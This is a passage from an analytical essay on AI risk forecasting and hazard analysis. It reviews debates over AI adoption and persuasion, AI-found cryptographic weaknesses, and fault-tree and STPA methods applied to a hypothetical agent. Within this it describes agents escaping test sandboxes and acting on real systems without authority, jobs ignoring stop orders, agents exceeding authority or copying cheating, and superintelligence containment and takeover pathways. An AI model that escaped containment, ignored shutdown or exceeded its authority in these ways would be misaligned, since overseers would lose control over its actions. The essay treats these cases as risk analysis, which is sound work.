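A better design would not help Agent K get past the first limit, but it might help it get past the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that engineers know many ways to strengthen such limits. Engineers can give a system only the access its task requires, make its actions reversible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when a measurement passes a set level. Narayanan and Kapoor don't favour having a person approve every action, because either the person tends to start approving actions without checking them or the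 product loses to a less safe competitor.

### How quickly people adopt AI

Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In 2025 he replied to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*.

Alexander's main disagreement is that he expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to overcome the other limits. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using AI, so slow adoption elsewhere would not delay them much. He thinks that once they had a superintelligence, they could use it to influence officials and reduce bureaucratic obstacles.

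Alexander also argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the wrong adopters. They reviewed about 50 uses of AI to predict people's behaviour, such as assessing the risk that a suspect will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Alexander replies that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, and that courts and hospitals are among the most cautious. The chatbot Grok is a good counterexample to the idea that conspicuous misbehaviour leads to a long delay in adoption. In July 2025 it called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owners withdrew it briefly, then restored it, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

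The two sides cite very different figures for how many doctors use AI. Alexander mentions a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They point out that a headline figure for "using AI" can include transcribing dictated notes. Neither percentage measures how often doctors change a treatment because of what the AI suggests, which would better indicate its power.

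Analysts can resolve part of the dispute by specifying which adopters matter for a given forecast. Economic forecasts depend on typical adopters, while accident forecasts depend much more on the least careful ones. Suppose 99 of 100 power companies wait ten years before letting AI control their equipment, and one does it next month. The average company's productivity will rise slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but the first serious accident could happen next month.

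The three groups that matter most in Alexander's scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but their reassurance therefore does not cover one of the areas where people might give AI the most dangerous kinds of power.

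### Giving power away

An AI system doesn't have to seize power if people hand it over. Alexander notes that workers often use chatbots against company policy, and he cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. He also repeats a suspicion that officials used a chatbot to work out President Trump's April 2025 tariffs, which is based on four popular models having produced a similar formula. The government denied it, and the resemblance is weak evidence because officials could have arrived at such a simple formula on their own.

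If the suspicion were true, the chatbot would have influenced world trade without any access to government computers. Its power would have come entirely from an official's decision to accept the answer, and taking away an AI's passwords does not reduce that kind of power.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the temptation to let AI do larger tasks from end to end. They expect errors to limit this, because poorly controlled AI is bad for business, and they want regulation to help. Errors are a better deterrent when they are frequent and visible. If Agent K makes a harmful change once in 50,000 jobs, a firm that runs 100 jobs a day will see one about every 500 days. By then the firm may have dismissed the engineers who knew how to do the work without the agent.

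### The forecasting and persuasion predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interest. If AI became far better at persuasion, many of the limits that depend on people would weaken.

The predictions have no deadline, so evidence can refute them but never finally confirm them. They also depend on what "meaningfully" means, and the authors admit they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human failings such as impatience.

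Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible error, which even a perfect forecaster can't avoid. For events with a true probability of 70%, it is 0.21. Someone who forecasts 60% every time will average 0.22, so they have very little left to gain. Narayanan and Kapoor think good human teams are already close to this limit.

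But the limit depends on the available information. If a forecaster who reads thousands of local news reports can tell that half of those events have a 95% chance and the other half 45%, the best possible average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15. Alexander similarly notes that professional pundits once looked like the best forecasters, until the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with better methods later improved on them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never considered the limit fixed, and that people can use the same new information and tools. The prediction then depends on whether a human team with AI still beats the AI alone.

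Tests have mostly compared AI with people working without it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which puts the same questions about future events to models and people. In October 2025 it reported an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, on a set of 200 questions, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. By extending the trend, it estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Those scores supported the prediction in 2025, but developers have long since replaced the models tested. The questions also cover subjects such as the weather and share prices, so even a better score for AI would not settle the claim about geopolitics.

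Persuasion is harder to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which the largest sacrifice by a participant was giving a £20 bonus to charity. People often do that voluntarily, so the result is weak evidence of whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

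A stronger test is *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, in which 1,242 Americans took part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Some quiz takers chatted with a person who could earn a bonus for steering them towards a particular answer, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Quiz takers gave the answer the persuader wanted about 68% of the time with Claude and 60% with a person. Claude's lead was larger when the persuader's answer was wrong, and quiz takers then lost money.

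This counts against the prediction but doesn't refute it. The human persuaders had a financial incentive but no professional training, and the sums were small. The quiz takers also didn't know they were acting against their interest. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the result is therefore about deception, but victims of fraud generally don't know this either. For example, an employee who gives a password to a fake technician thinks they are helping.

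Even if the prediction is right, AI could gain power through numbers. If each of Agent K's 40,000 copies held 20 conversations a day and succeeded in one out of 1,000, no more often than a human fraudster, together they would succeed 800 times a day. Spam filters and bank checks would stop some of these attempts, but they would have to handle more than any human gang could make.

### The joint statement and the positions in 2026

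In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk with three of *AI 2027*'s authors and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists eleven points of agreement. Much of the agreement depends on their definition of "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply.

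Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be normal if developers built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. They agree that alignment remains unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. Both think AI should not autonomously control critical systems such as data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions. They also agree that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, so they want companies to disclose capabilities, safety measures and incidents.

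They still disagree about timing and which protections would work later. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. The *AI 2027* authors also think that outside controls will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, which would leave alignment as the essential protection.

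Both sides thought AI might match or beat experts on existing benchmarks, even ARC-AGI-3, by 2027 or 2028. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 with an adapted setup. Both sides also expected AI to remain mostly a tool, unable to work independently for long periods, until strong AGI. That description is already doubtful, because agents now work for days on loosely defined engineering problems.

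Narayanan still expects the transformation to take decades, as he told the magazine Persuasion in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. But he now gives more prominence to the main exception, a discontinuity such as one caused by self-improvement. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defended the framework "unless and until" one occurs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In its founders' first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

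The *AI 2027* camp has turned to policy. On a Lawfare podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo discussed "AI 2040", a roadmap he and his colleagues wrote for delaying superintelligence. They test its proposals by describing in detail what might happen if governments adopted them.

Such a delay would probably require what Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call extraordinary measures. A measure is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before there is evidence of harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They wrote *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* in May in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of jobs but not of safety.

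Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although slow organisational change delays the economic effects of AI, an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before causing harm. For misuse, they therefore ask instead whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They favour resilience measures, such as testing the security of hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA. They oppose trying to prevent most people from having capable AI, because they think rivals can match the leading models within months. AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, which nuclear weapons need and which is hard to obtain.

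A few months can still matter if defenders use them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that giving them early access could help. Their strongest point is that a restriction that gains only a few months is useless unless somebody repairs the defences in that time.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, think that both camps pay too little attention to social institutions. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell says that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about AI's social consequences. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Shalizi compare AI, much as Krier does, to institutions that simplify the world, such as markets and bureaucracies. A price summarises what buyers want and what production costs, and an official form reduces a family's circumstances to a few boxes. A language model summarises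 the statistical patterns in an enormous body of text.

Such summaries leave things out, often to the disadvantage of particular people. A model trained to do well on average may do worse in rare cases in order to do better in common ones. If a welfare office adopts it, an applicant in unusual circumstances may get a wrong decision, and the output may not show that the case was unusual. The office holds part of the power here, since it decided whose circumstances the system should handle well.

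Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. This is their least convincing claim, because companies now train models to pursue goals over long tasks. The comparison with bureaucracies doesn't depend on that claim, because a bureaucracy can have great power over people and be very hard to stop without having a mind of its own.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

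On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) named no algorithms and withheld the methods. The companies had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

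**Capability.** Signs of this ability had appeared in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and to find a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, but the December findings concern algorithms that are. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed those findings are new and valid.

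A valid attack can still be impractical. An attack that cuts the work of breaking a cipher from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2¹⁰⁰ is about 270 million times faster, but a computer that performs a billion billion steps a second would still need 40,000 years. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that anyone can check a complete break by running the code, as with the HAWK attack, which took a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Smaller improvements often need experts to check them. The December methods are secret, so outsiders can't tell how close those methods come to a complete break. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) says the Financial Times reported that the methods do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

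To use a weakness, an attacker needs the method, enough computing power, and access to messages or systems that rely on the algorithm. The companies have restricted access to their findings. OpenAI had taken a related step in September, when it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company planned a broad release but limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers at first.

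Secrecy may not last, since two companies separately found weaknesses and everyone now knows there is something to find. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser warns against assuming that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. These may hinder the companies' customers, but they don't affect models that other developers release, and they don't control a model inside the laboratory that is doing the research. What that model could do with a discovery depends on the permissions its developers have given it.

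Replacements for the vulnerable cryptographic algorithms already exist, and organisations had begun moving to them because of the threat from quantum computers. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green argued in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding weaknesses in the existing algorithms. But replacing them takes time, because someone has to update each browser, bank system and connected device. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish their move in the first half of 2027, and on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to hurry.

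The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple rule for deciding whether such a move is too slow. If data must stay secret for x years, replacement takes y years, and a practical attack will exist in z years, some data is at risk when

x + y > z

If a hospital must keep medical records private for ten years and needs two years to change its systems, an attack that arrives within twelve years puts those records at risk. An eavesdropper can copy the encrypted records now and read them later. The rule matters less for digital signatures, where the main danger is that someone forges one while people still accept the old algorithm.

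Nobody outside the two companies and the governments they have briefed can estimate z well. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), measured how far models that anyone can download trail the best public ones. If the same delay applied to these findings, a downloadable model could reproduce them in June or July 2027, about when the two companies plan to finish their own switch. The delay could be longer, because the models that made the discoveries are unreleased. Most hospitals and small firms will take longer to switch than an AI company.

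Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that a major advance in capability has not yet given anyone the power to read the world's messages. People controlled access to the system, defenders learned of the weakness first, and the lasting remedy is to replace the algorithms, which works no matter who finds the weakness next. The case also fits their account of encryption policy. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software, and after it gave up, encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce.

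Alexander's side can claim that the weaknesses were found quickly, but fixing them depends on slow institutions. Delays that protect workers from sudden automation leave hospitals exposed longer. It can also point out that the unreleased models produced the attacks before any outside defender knew about them. A misaligned model with network access would have had the same head start. The companies have reported no attempt by a model to use the weaknesses, so the case is evidence about capability, not disposition.

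## Tracing failures from a system through society

A flaw in a cipher, or an agent that ignores a stop order, causes widespread harm only if something carries its effects beyond where they began. Engineers in older industries look for ways this could happen before an accident occurs, and AI analysts have begun to borrow three of their methods. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system. STPA, the newest of the three, starts from the commands people and machines give.

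### Fault trees

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) explains the procedure. The analyst chooses one unwanted outcome, the top event, and writes beneath it the events that could cause it. The analyst joins these with an AND gate if all of them must happen, or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst then does the same for each cause, until the tree ends in basic events such as a broken valve or a human error.

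For Agent K, the top event could be a job still running an hour after the maker ordered it to stop. This happens only if the order fails and the staff don't notice that the job is still running. The probabilities here are invented.

| Basic event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A. The job is on a server missing from the maker's register, so the order never reaches it | 1% |
| B. The order reaches the job, but the job continues | 0.1% |
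| C. A scan of the network misses the job | 10% |
| D. Nobody acts on the scan's results in time | 5% |

The top event happens if at least one of A and B happens and at least one of C and D happens. The smallest combinations that cause it, which engineers call minimal cut sets, are A with C, A with D, B with C, and B with D. If the events are independent, these combinations have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.01% and 0.005%, which add up to about 0.17%.

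Now suppose the scan takes its list of servers from the same register. A server missing from the register is then also missing from the scan, so A causes the top event on its own. The total rises about sixfold, to just over 1%, although every part is as reliable as before. NASA warns about such common causes. If a whole batch of valves has the same defect, a spare from that batch doesn't help. In Agent K's case, the maker could base the scan on bills for rented servers instead of the register.

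A fault tree covers only the causes of its top event, and only those the analyst considers realistic. The tree above would not help anyone foresee Agent K deleting a customer's backups.

An event tree runs in the other direction, from a first event to its possible outcomes. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company releasing a model that can devise very convincing phishing schemes. The tree branches on whether criminals adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the attack, and whether the attack reaches critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure.

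### Failure modes and effects analysis

In this method, the analyst lists the parts of a system and asks how each could fail, what would cause the failure, how it would affect the rest of the system, and how anyone would notice. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adapts the method to AI. The table applies some of the paper's failure modes to Agent K.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Warning sign | Control |
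|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | A false or outdated note stays in its files | It repeats a mistake in later jobs | The same unsupported claim keeps returning | Expiry dates, and a record of each note's origin |
| Tools | A supplier changes the format of a command | It alters the wrong records | A sudden rise in tool errors | Format checks and a circuit breaker |
| Permissions | A password opens more than the job requires | A mistake about the target destroys live data | Requests outside the scope of the job | Narrow permissions, and a separate program that checks each action |
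| Handoffs between copies | A summary leaves out a restriction | A subagent does forbidden work | Facts disappear from one handoff to the next | Checking each action against the original instruction |

Many analysts also score each failure mode for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiply the three scores to set priorities. This can give a rare disaster the same priority as a frequent nuisance. For example, a failure with severity 10, likelihood 2 and difficulty 5 scores 100, and so does one with severity 2, likelihood 10 and difficulty 5. Analysts therefore also need to consider severity separately.

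The method works well for the components around a model, such as databases and access controls, but less well for the model itself. Developers fit billions of internal values to data rather than designing parts with known functions, so there is no parts list to go through.

### STPA

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the lander extended its legs, the sensors on them falsely signalled touchdown. Engineers expected this noise, but the software's requirements did not mention it, so the software shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In a more ordinary example, a car rental company in Washington state fitted an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The motion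 of a ferry triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until tow trucks had removed the cars.

STPA has four steps:

1. The analyst names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states of the system that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws a control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe.
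4. The analyst works out why an unsafe command might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

In the third step, there are four ways for a command to be unsafe.

| Problem with the command | Example with Agent K's stop order |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The maker sends no order while a job is deleting a customer's records |
| Someone gives it in the wrong situation | The order interrupts a database repair and leaves the records unreadable |
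| It comes too early, too late or out of sequence | The order arrives after the job has started copies elsewhere |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The maker lifts a pause before anyone has repaired the fault |

The fourth step often depends on what a controller has recorded about the thing it controls, which engineers call its process model. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains that the false signal in the Mars crash made the lander's process model show the craft already on the ground, where turning off the engines would have been the correct command.

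The two services that might replace Agent K, one that restarts stopped jobs and one that rents servers, have the same kind of fault. Each does its task properly, so a search for broken parts would probably find nothing wrong with either. A control structure would show that the restarting service receives no information about why a job stopped. Engineers could then supply that information and add a rule that a job stopped by the maker may restart only with the maker's permission.

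Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, and at lower cost. They are promoting their own method and refer readers to workshop presentations for the details, so the claim needs independent confirmation. STPA also produces no probabilities to help an analyst who finds fifty scenarios decide which to deal with first.

### Choosing a method for AI

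Fault trees suit AI when everyone agrees which accident to prevent and its causes are reasonably well known, as with a failed shutdown or the theft of a model. Failure modes and effects analysis suits a company assembling a product from a model, a database and several tools that wants to check each connection. STPA suits agents best, because people and software share control of them and much of the danger lies in how the two interact. Analysts can also start it before a design exists. Before using any of the three methods, the analyst needs a description of the system's properties, including its permissions and human checks.

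*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods that worked for nuclear power are a poor fit for the most capable AI. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study could break a meltdown into smaller failures and give each a probability because engineers could specify in advance how a reactor might fail. General-purpose AI is harder to analyze this way because it works in open-ended settings and its errors can look like correct answers.

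One response is to estimate risk less precisely. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and Avyay M., 2025) starts from aspects of a system, such as its capabilities and what it has access to, and traces routes to social harm both forwards and backwards. It reports risk in bands and records the assumptions behind them, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure to two decimal places. Touzet and colleagues add that a benchmark score belongs at the start of such an analysis. The score is evidence about a source of danger, but it doesn't measure the probability or amount of harm.

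### A fault tree for superintelligence

None of these methods requires the system to exist. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a superintelligence that takes control from humanity and then causes a major global catastrophe. They define superintelligence more strictly than Bostrom does, as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. The top event requires all six of these conditions:

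- Superintelligence through repeated self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree then divides some of the conditions further. A seed AI could have a new design or could copy a human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into digital form and running the simulation. Barrett and Baum also mark where people could intervene. For example, review boards could stop risky projects or require them to use containment.

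This improves on a general warning because someone who doubts the conclusion has to say which of six conditions might not hold, and someone who accepts it can see where money might help. But Barrett and Baum could not assign probabilities to the branches because many of the values were highly uncertain, so they treated every event as either true or false. Several branches end in a box labelled "other", for failure modes nobody has thought of.

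Some of the tree's gates are undecided. For example, the tree includes four kinds of safety measure that developers might build into a seed AI, such as safe goals and goals that stay stable as the AI improves. It was unclear whether any one of these would be enough or all four were necessary, so their gate is marked "AND/OR?". If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance of overall failure is 6% when one success is enough and 94% when all four must succeed.

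The paper's account of containment has a similar problem. It first says containment fails if the limits on self-improvement *or* the controls on the resulting superintelligence fail. It then restates this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* escaping control. If each failure independently has a 10% chance, the chance that containment fails is 19% under the first version and 1% under the second.

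Agent K's maker can audit its servers to replace an invented probability with a measured one. Some of Barrett and Baum's branches can also be checked, since an inspector can find out whether developers use any containment. But inspecting existing systems cannot directly show whether a superintelligence would be deterred.

### Causes that affect many branches

Hendrycks and Mazeika apply hazard analysis to extreme risks but warn against looking for a single root cause, because in complex systems causes can form loops and many factors can contribute to one accident. They list factors such as safety culture, pressure to work faster, competition, the size of the safety team, and alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because so many are false.

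These factors change the probabilities at the bottom of a fault tree. If the scan for Agent K's jobs produces 200 false alarms a day, the chance that nobody acts on a real one might rise from 5% to 50%. The chance of the top event would then roughly quadruple (assuming again that the scan doesn't depend on the register). A deadline could have a wider effect by making staff neglect the register, the scan and the alarms at once.

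Hendrycks and Mazeika sort risks by whether they arise in the AI system, the organisation that operates it, or wider society. They also match kinds of research to the factors in their risk formula. Robustness research makes systems less vulnerable, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and alignment reduces the hazards that come from the model itself. A fourth kind, which they call systemic safety, deals with the system's surroundings, for example by making it harder for criminals to misuse AI. A tool that detects unusual behaviour might reveal a new failure mode, trigger a safe shutdown and reduce false alarms.

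They also argue that researchers should not have to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure. This is reasonable for something like safety culture, which has diffuse effects, but it makes almost any research easier to present as safety work. A researcher who claims an indirect benefit should therefore at least name the factor that would change and a way to measure it.

### From a local failure to a permanent loss

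A broken system is still a long way from a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, published in October, set out a chain of events that could connect the two. They count three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. (Barrett and Baum had assumed, without endorsing it, that losing control was not a catastrophe in itself.)

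| Step in the chain | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A failure or misuse has effects outside the AI system | Records of the system's permissions and of who acts on its output |
| The effects spread widely | A map of which services depend on one another, and on the same model |
| Intervention fails | Shutdown drills that time how long staff take to notice and respond |
| The damage threatens civilisation | Estimates of how long food, power and health care would last |
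| Recovery fails | Reasons why survivors could never rebuild or regain control |

Each step needs separate evidence because a different mechanism drives it. An agent escaping from a test environment supports the first step, but it isn't evidence about whether hospitals have backup systems. Studies of power grids can show how failures spread between networks without showing that nobody could stop them. Recovery is the hardest step to argue about because past disasters have killed enormous numbers of people without ending civilisation, and a society that has not recovered after ten years may still recover after fifty.

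The steps can also reinforce one another. If a failure cuts communications, emergency teams cannot coordinate, repairs take longer and the communications stay down. Switching the AI off may not end such a process, because other systems and people may already have acted on its output. Staff may also hesitate to switch it off if a hospital or power grid depends on it.

Sienicki and Sienicki express the total risk as

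P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential outcome, C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if such a catastrophe happens. The formula's last term covers routes to an existential outcome with no sudden catastrophe. The paper does not estimate any of these quantities, but the formula helps to prevent the mistake of judging a safety measure by Q alone. Suppose there is a 9% chance of a catastrophe that humanity would survive and recover from, and a 1% chance of one it would not. Q is then 90%. A safety measure that cuts the first chance to 1% and the second to 0.5% halves the existential risk from catastrophes, but it also lowers Q to 67%, which could be mistaken for a sign that the measure had made things worse.

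No step requires superintelligence. A modest system can matter a great deal if enough services depend on it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this does not show that a modest system could cause an existential outcome. Showing that would require evidence for the whole chain.

### A thousand deployments and one shared fault

How far a failure spreads depends heavily on whether systems fail separately or together. If a thousand organisations each use an AI system with a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day, the expected number of failures is one a day. This is true whether the systems fail independently or share a fault that makes them all fail on the same day.

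| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure in a day | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail on the same day | 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ | 0.001 |
| Chance of a year with no failures | About 10⁻¹⁵⁹ | 69% |

Repair teams have about one system to fix each day when failures are independent, but when systems share a fault, the teams usually have none to fix and then get a thousand in one day. If they can repair only ten a day, the last organisation waits more than three months.

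The bottom row shows why a good safety record can mislead. A year without failures would be overwhelming evidence against independent failures at this rate, but it is more likely than not if the systems share a single fault. Testing one system cannot distinguish the two cases, because its chance of failing is the same in both.

Real systems fall between these extremes. If only 1% of each system's chance of failure comes from a shared fault, the chance that all of them fail together is still about 1 in 100,000 per day. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they advise against multiplying agents' failure rates as if the failures were independent. An analyst should therefore ask which models, suppliers, login services and update schedules the deployments share.

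This calculation doesn't depend on how intelligent the systems are, so a thousand copies of a simple program for scheduling hospital appointments would give the same figures.

### Security tests that reached real systems

Pan and colleagues discuss recent cybersecurity tests in which AI agents got past the tests' limits and affected real systems. The testers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards. The table shows the four levels at which something went wrong.

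| Level | Failure |
|---|---|
| Technical parts | The agent found a route out of the sandbox |
| The agent's cycle of planning and acting | It kept going past the limits of the test |
| Conduct | It acted on real systems without authority |
| Oversight | People supervised the test environment too weakly |

Training an agent to respect limits might prevent the second and third failures, but it would leave the route out of the sandbox open. Pan and colleagues therefore also recommend controls outside the agent, such as a network that blocks every address not on an approved list.

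These tests are evidence for the first step in the chain, because the agents had effects outside the test. They do not show that such effects would spread widely. We also cannot calculate a failure rate from them, because incident reports do not show how many similar tests ran without incident.

AI can also start the chain without malfunctioning. Suppose researchers use an AI model to find a serious flaw in software that runs most websites. They report it privately, but the details leak on the day the fix comes out, and some organisations close their sites until they have installed it. If a tenth of the remaining vulnerable sites install the fix each day, about 4% will still be vulnerable to an attacker who needs 30 days to develop an attack. If the attacker needs only two days, perhaps with AI's help, 81% will be. A hazard analysis limited to broken or hostile AI would miss this danger.

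### Agents that affect one another

Faults can also pass from one agent to another. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) recommends starting from typical arrangements of agents, because each arrangement is prone to different failures. Pan and colleagues describe how errors can spread in three arrangements.

| Arrangement | How errors spread |
|---|---|
| A chain, in which each agent passes its work to the next | Repeated summaries lose evidence |
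| A hub, in which one agent coordinates the others | A mistake by the coordinator can affect every agent |
| A group in which all the agents exchange messages | The agents can reinforce a false consensus |

Long chains of handoffs can also weaken restrictions. If each handoff has a 95% chance of preserving a restriction, the restriction has about a 60% chance of surviving ten handoffs. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents in some centralised hierarchies exceeded their authority more often as tasks passed through more levels, even when they completed more of the work. In those cases, a company that measured only completed work would see an improvement and miss the violations.

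Bad habits could also spread between agents. Suppose an agent that sees a teammate cheat on a task has a 40% chance of cheating too. If three honest agents see each cheat, it leads to 1.2 new ones on average and cheating spreads, but if only two see it, the average is 0.8 and cheating dies out. If agents do copy one another like this, limiting which of them can see one another's work could be an easy safeguard.

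Extra agents that check the work help much more if they judge it independently. Suppose three agents vote on whether a software change is safe, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the second and third agents copy the first, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, yet a unanimous vote looks more reassuring than a single opinion. Pan and colleagues recommend keeping the agents' judgements separate until there is good reason to combine them.

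Controlled tests can show whether these mechanisms exist. To estimate how often they cause failures in ordinary companies, analysts would also need records from real teams, including how many tasks the teams completed without failures.

### Slow routes to catastrophe

Some routes to catastrophe have no dramatic first failure. *TASRA* (Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible. Its six types are harm for which nobody in particular is accountable, impact bigger than the AI's makers expected, impact worse than they expected, harm the makers knowingly accept as a side effect, use by criminals, and use by states.

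They illustrate the first type with a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that helps managers and gradually replaces them. The more automated companies outcompete the others and trade more and more with each other. No company intends any harm, but together they use up resources that people need to survive. Fault trees are awkward to use here because no part fails, and each company's decision is sensible given what its competitors are doing.

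*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a superintelligence causes a sudden catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, insecure software, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society over many years. Society then collapses after a shock it could once have absorbed. Someone who studies each harm separately may find them all tolerable and miss the danger of their combined effect.

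Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI takes over these roles, institutions lose a reason to look after people, even if every AI system does what its operator wants. The losses could reinforce one another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes.

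The comparison with oil is suggestive, but Norway is a counterexample. It has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. Dependence on citizens is therefore only one of the reasons for governments to serve them.

Another objection is that people with trustworthy AI assistants would see the problem coming and ask for help preventing it. That would improve their chances, but good individual assistants do not automatically solve a collective problem. A company warned about the production web still loses business if it alone stops automating.

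One difficulty for Kasirzadeh's account is that societies also repair themselves. A wave of fraud leads banks to tighten their checks, and a failure in one hospital can prompt improvements in others. Harms accumulate only if they arrive faster than people deal with them, so the account needs evidence about both rates.

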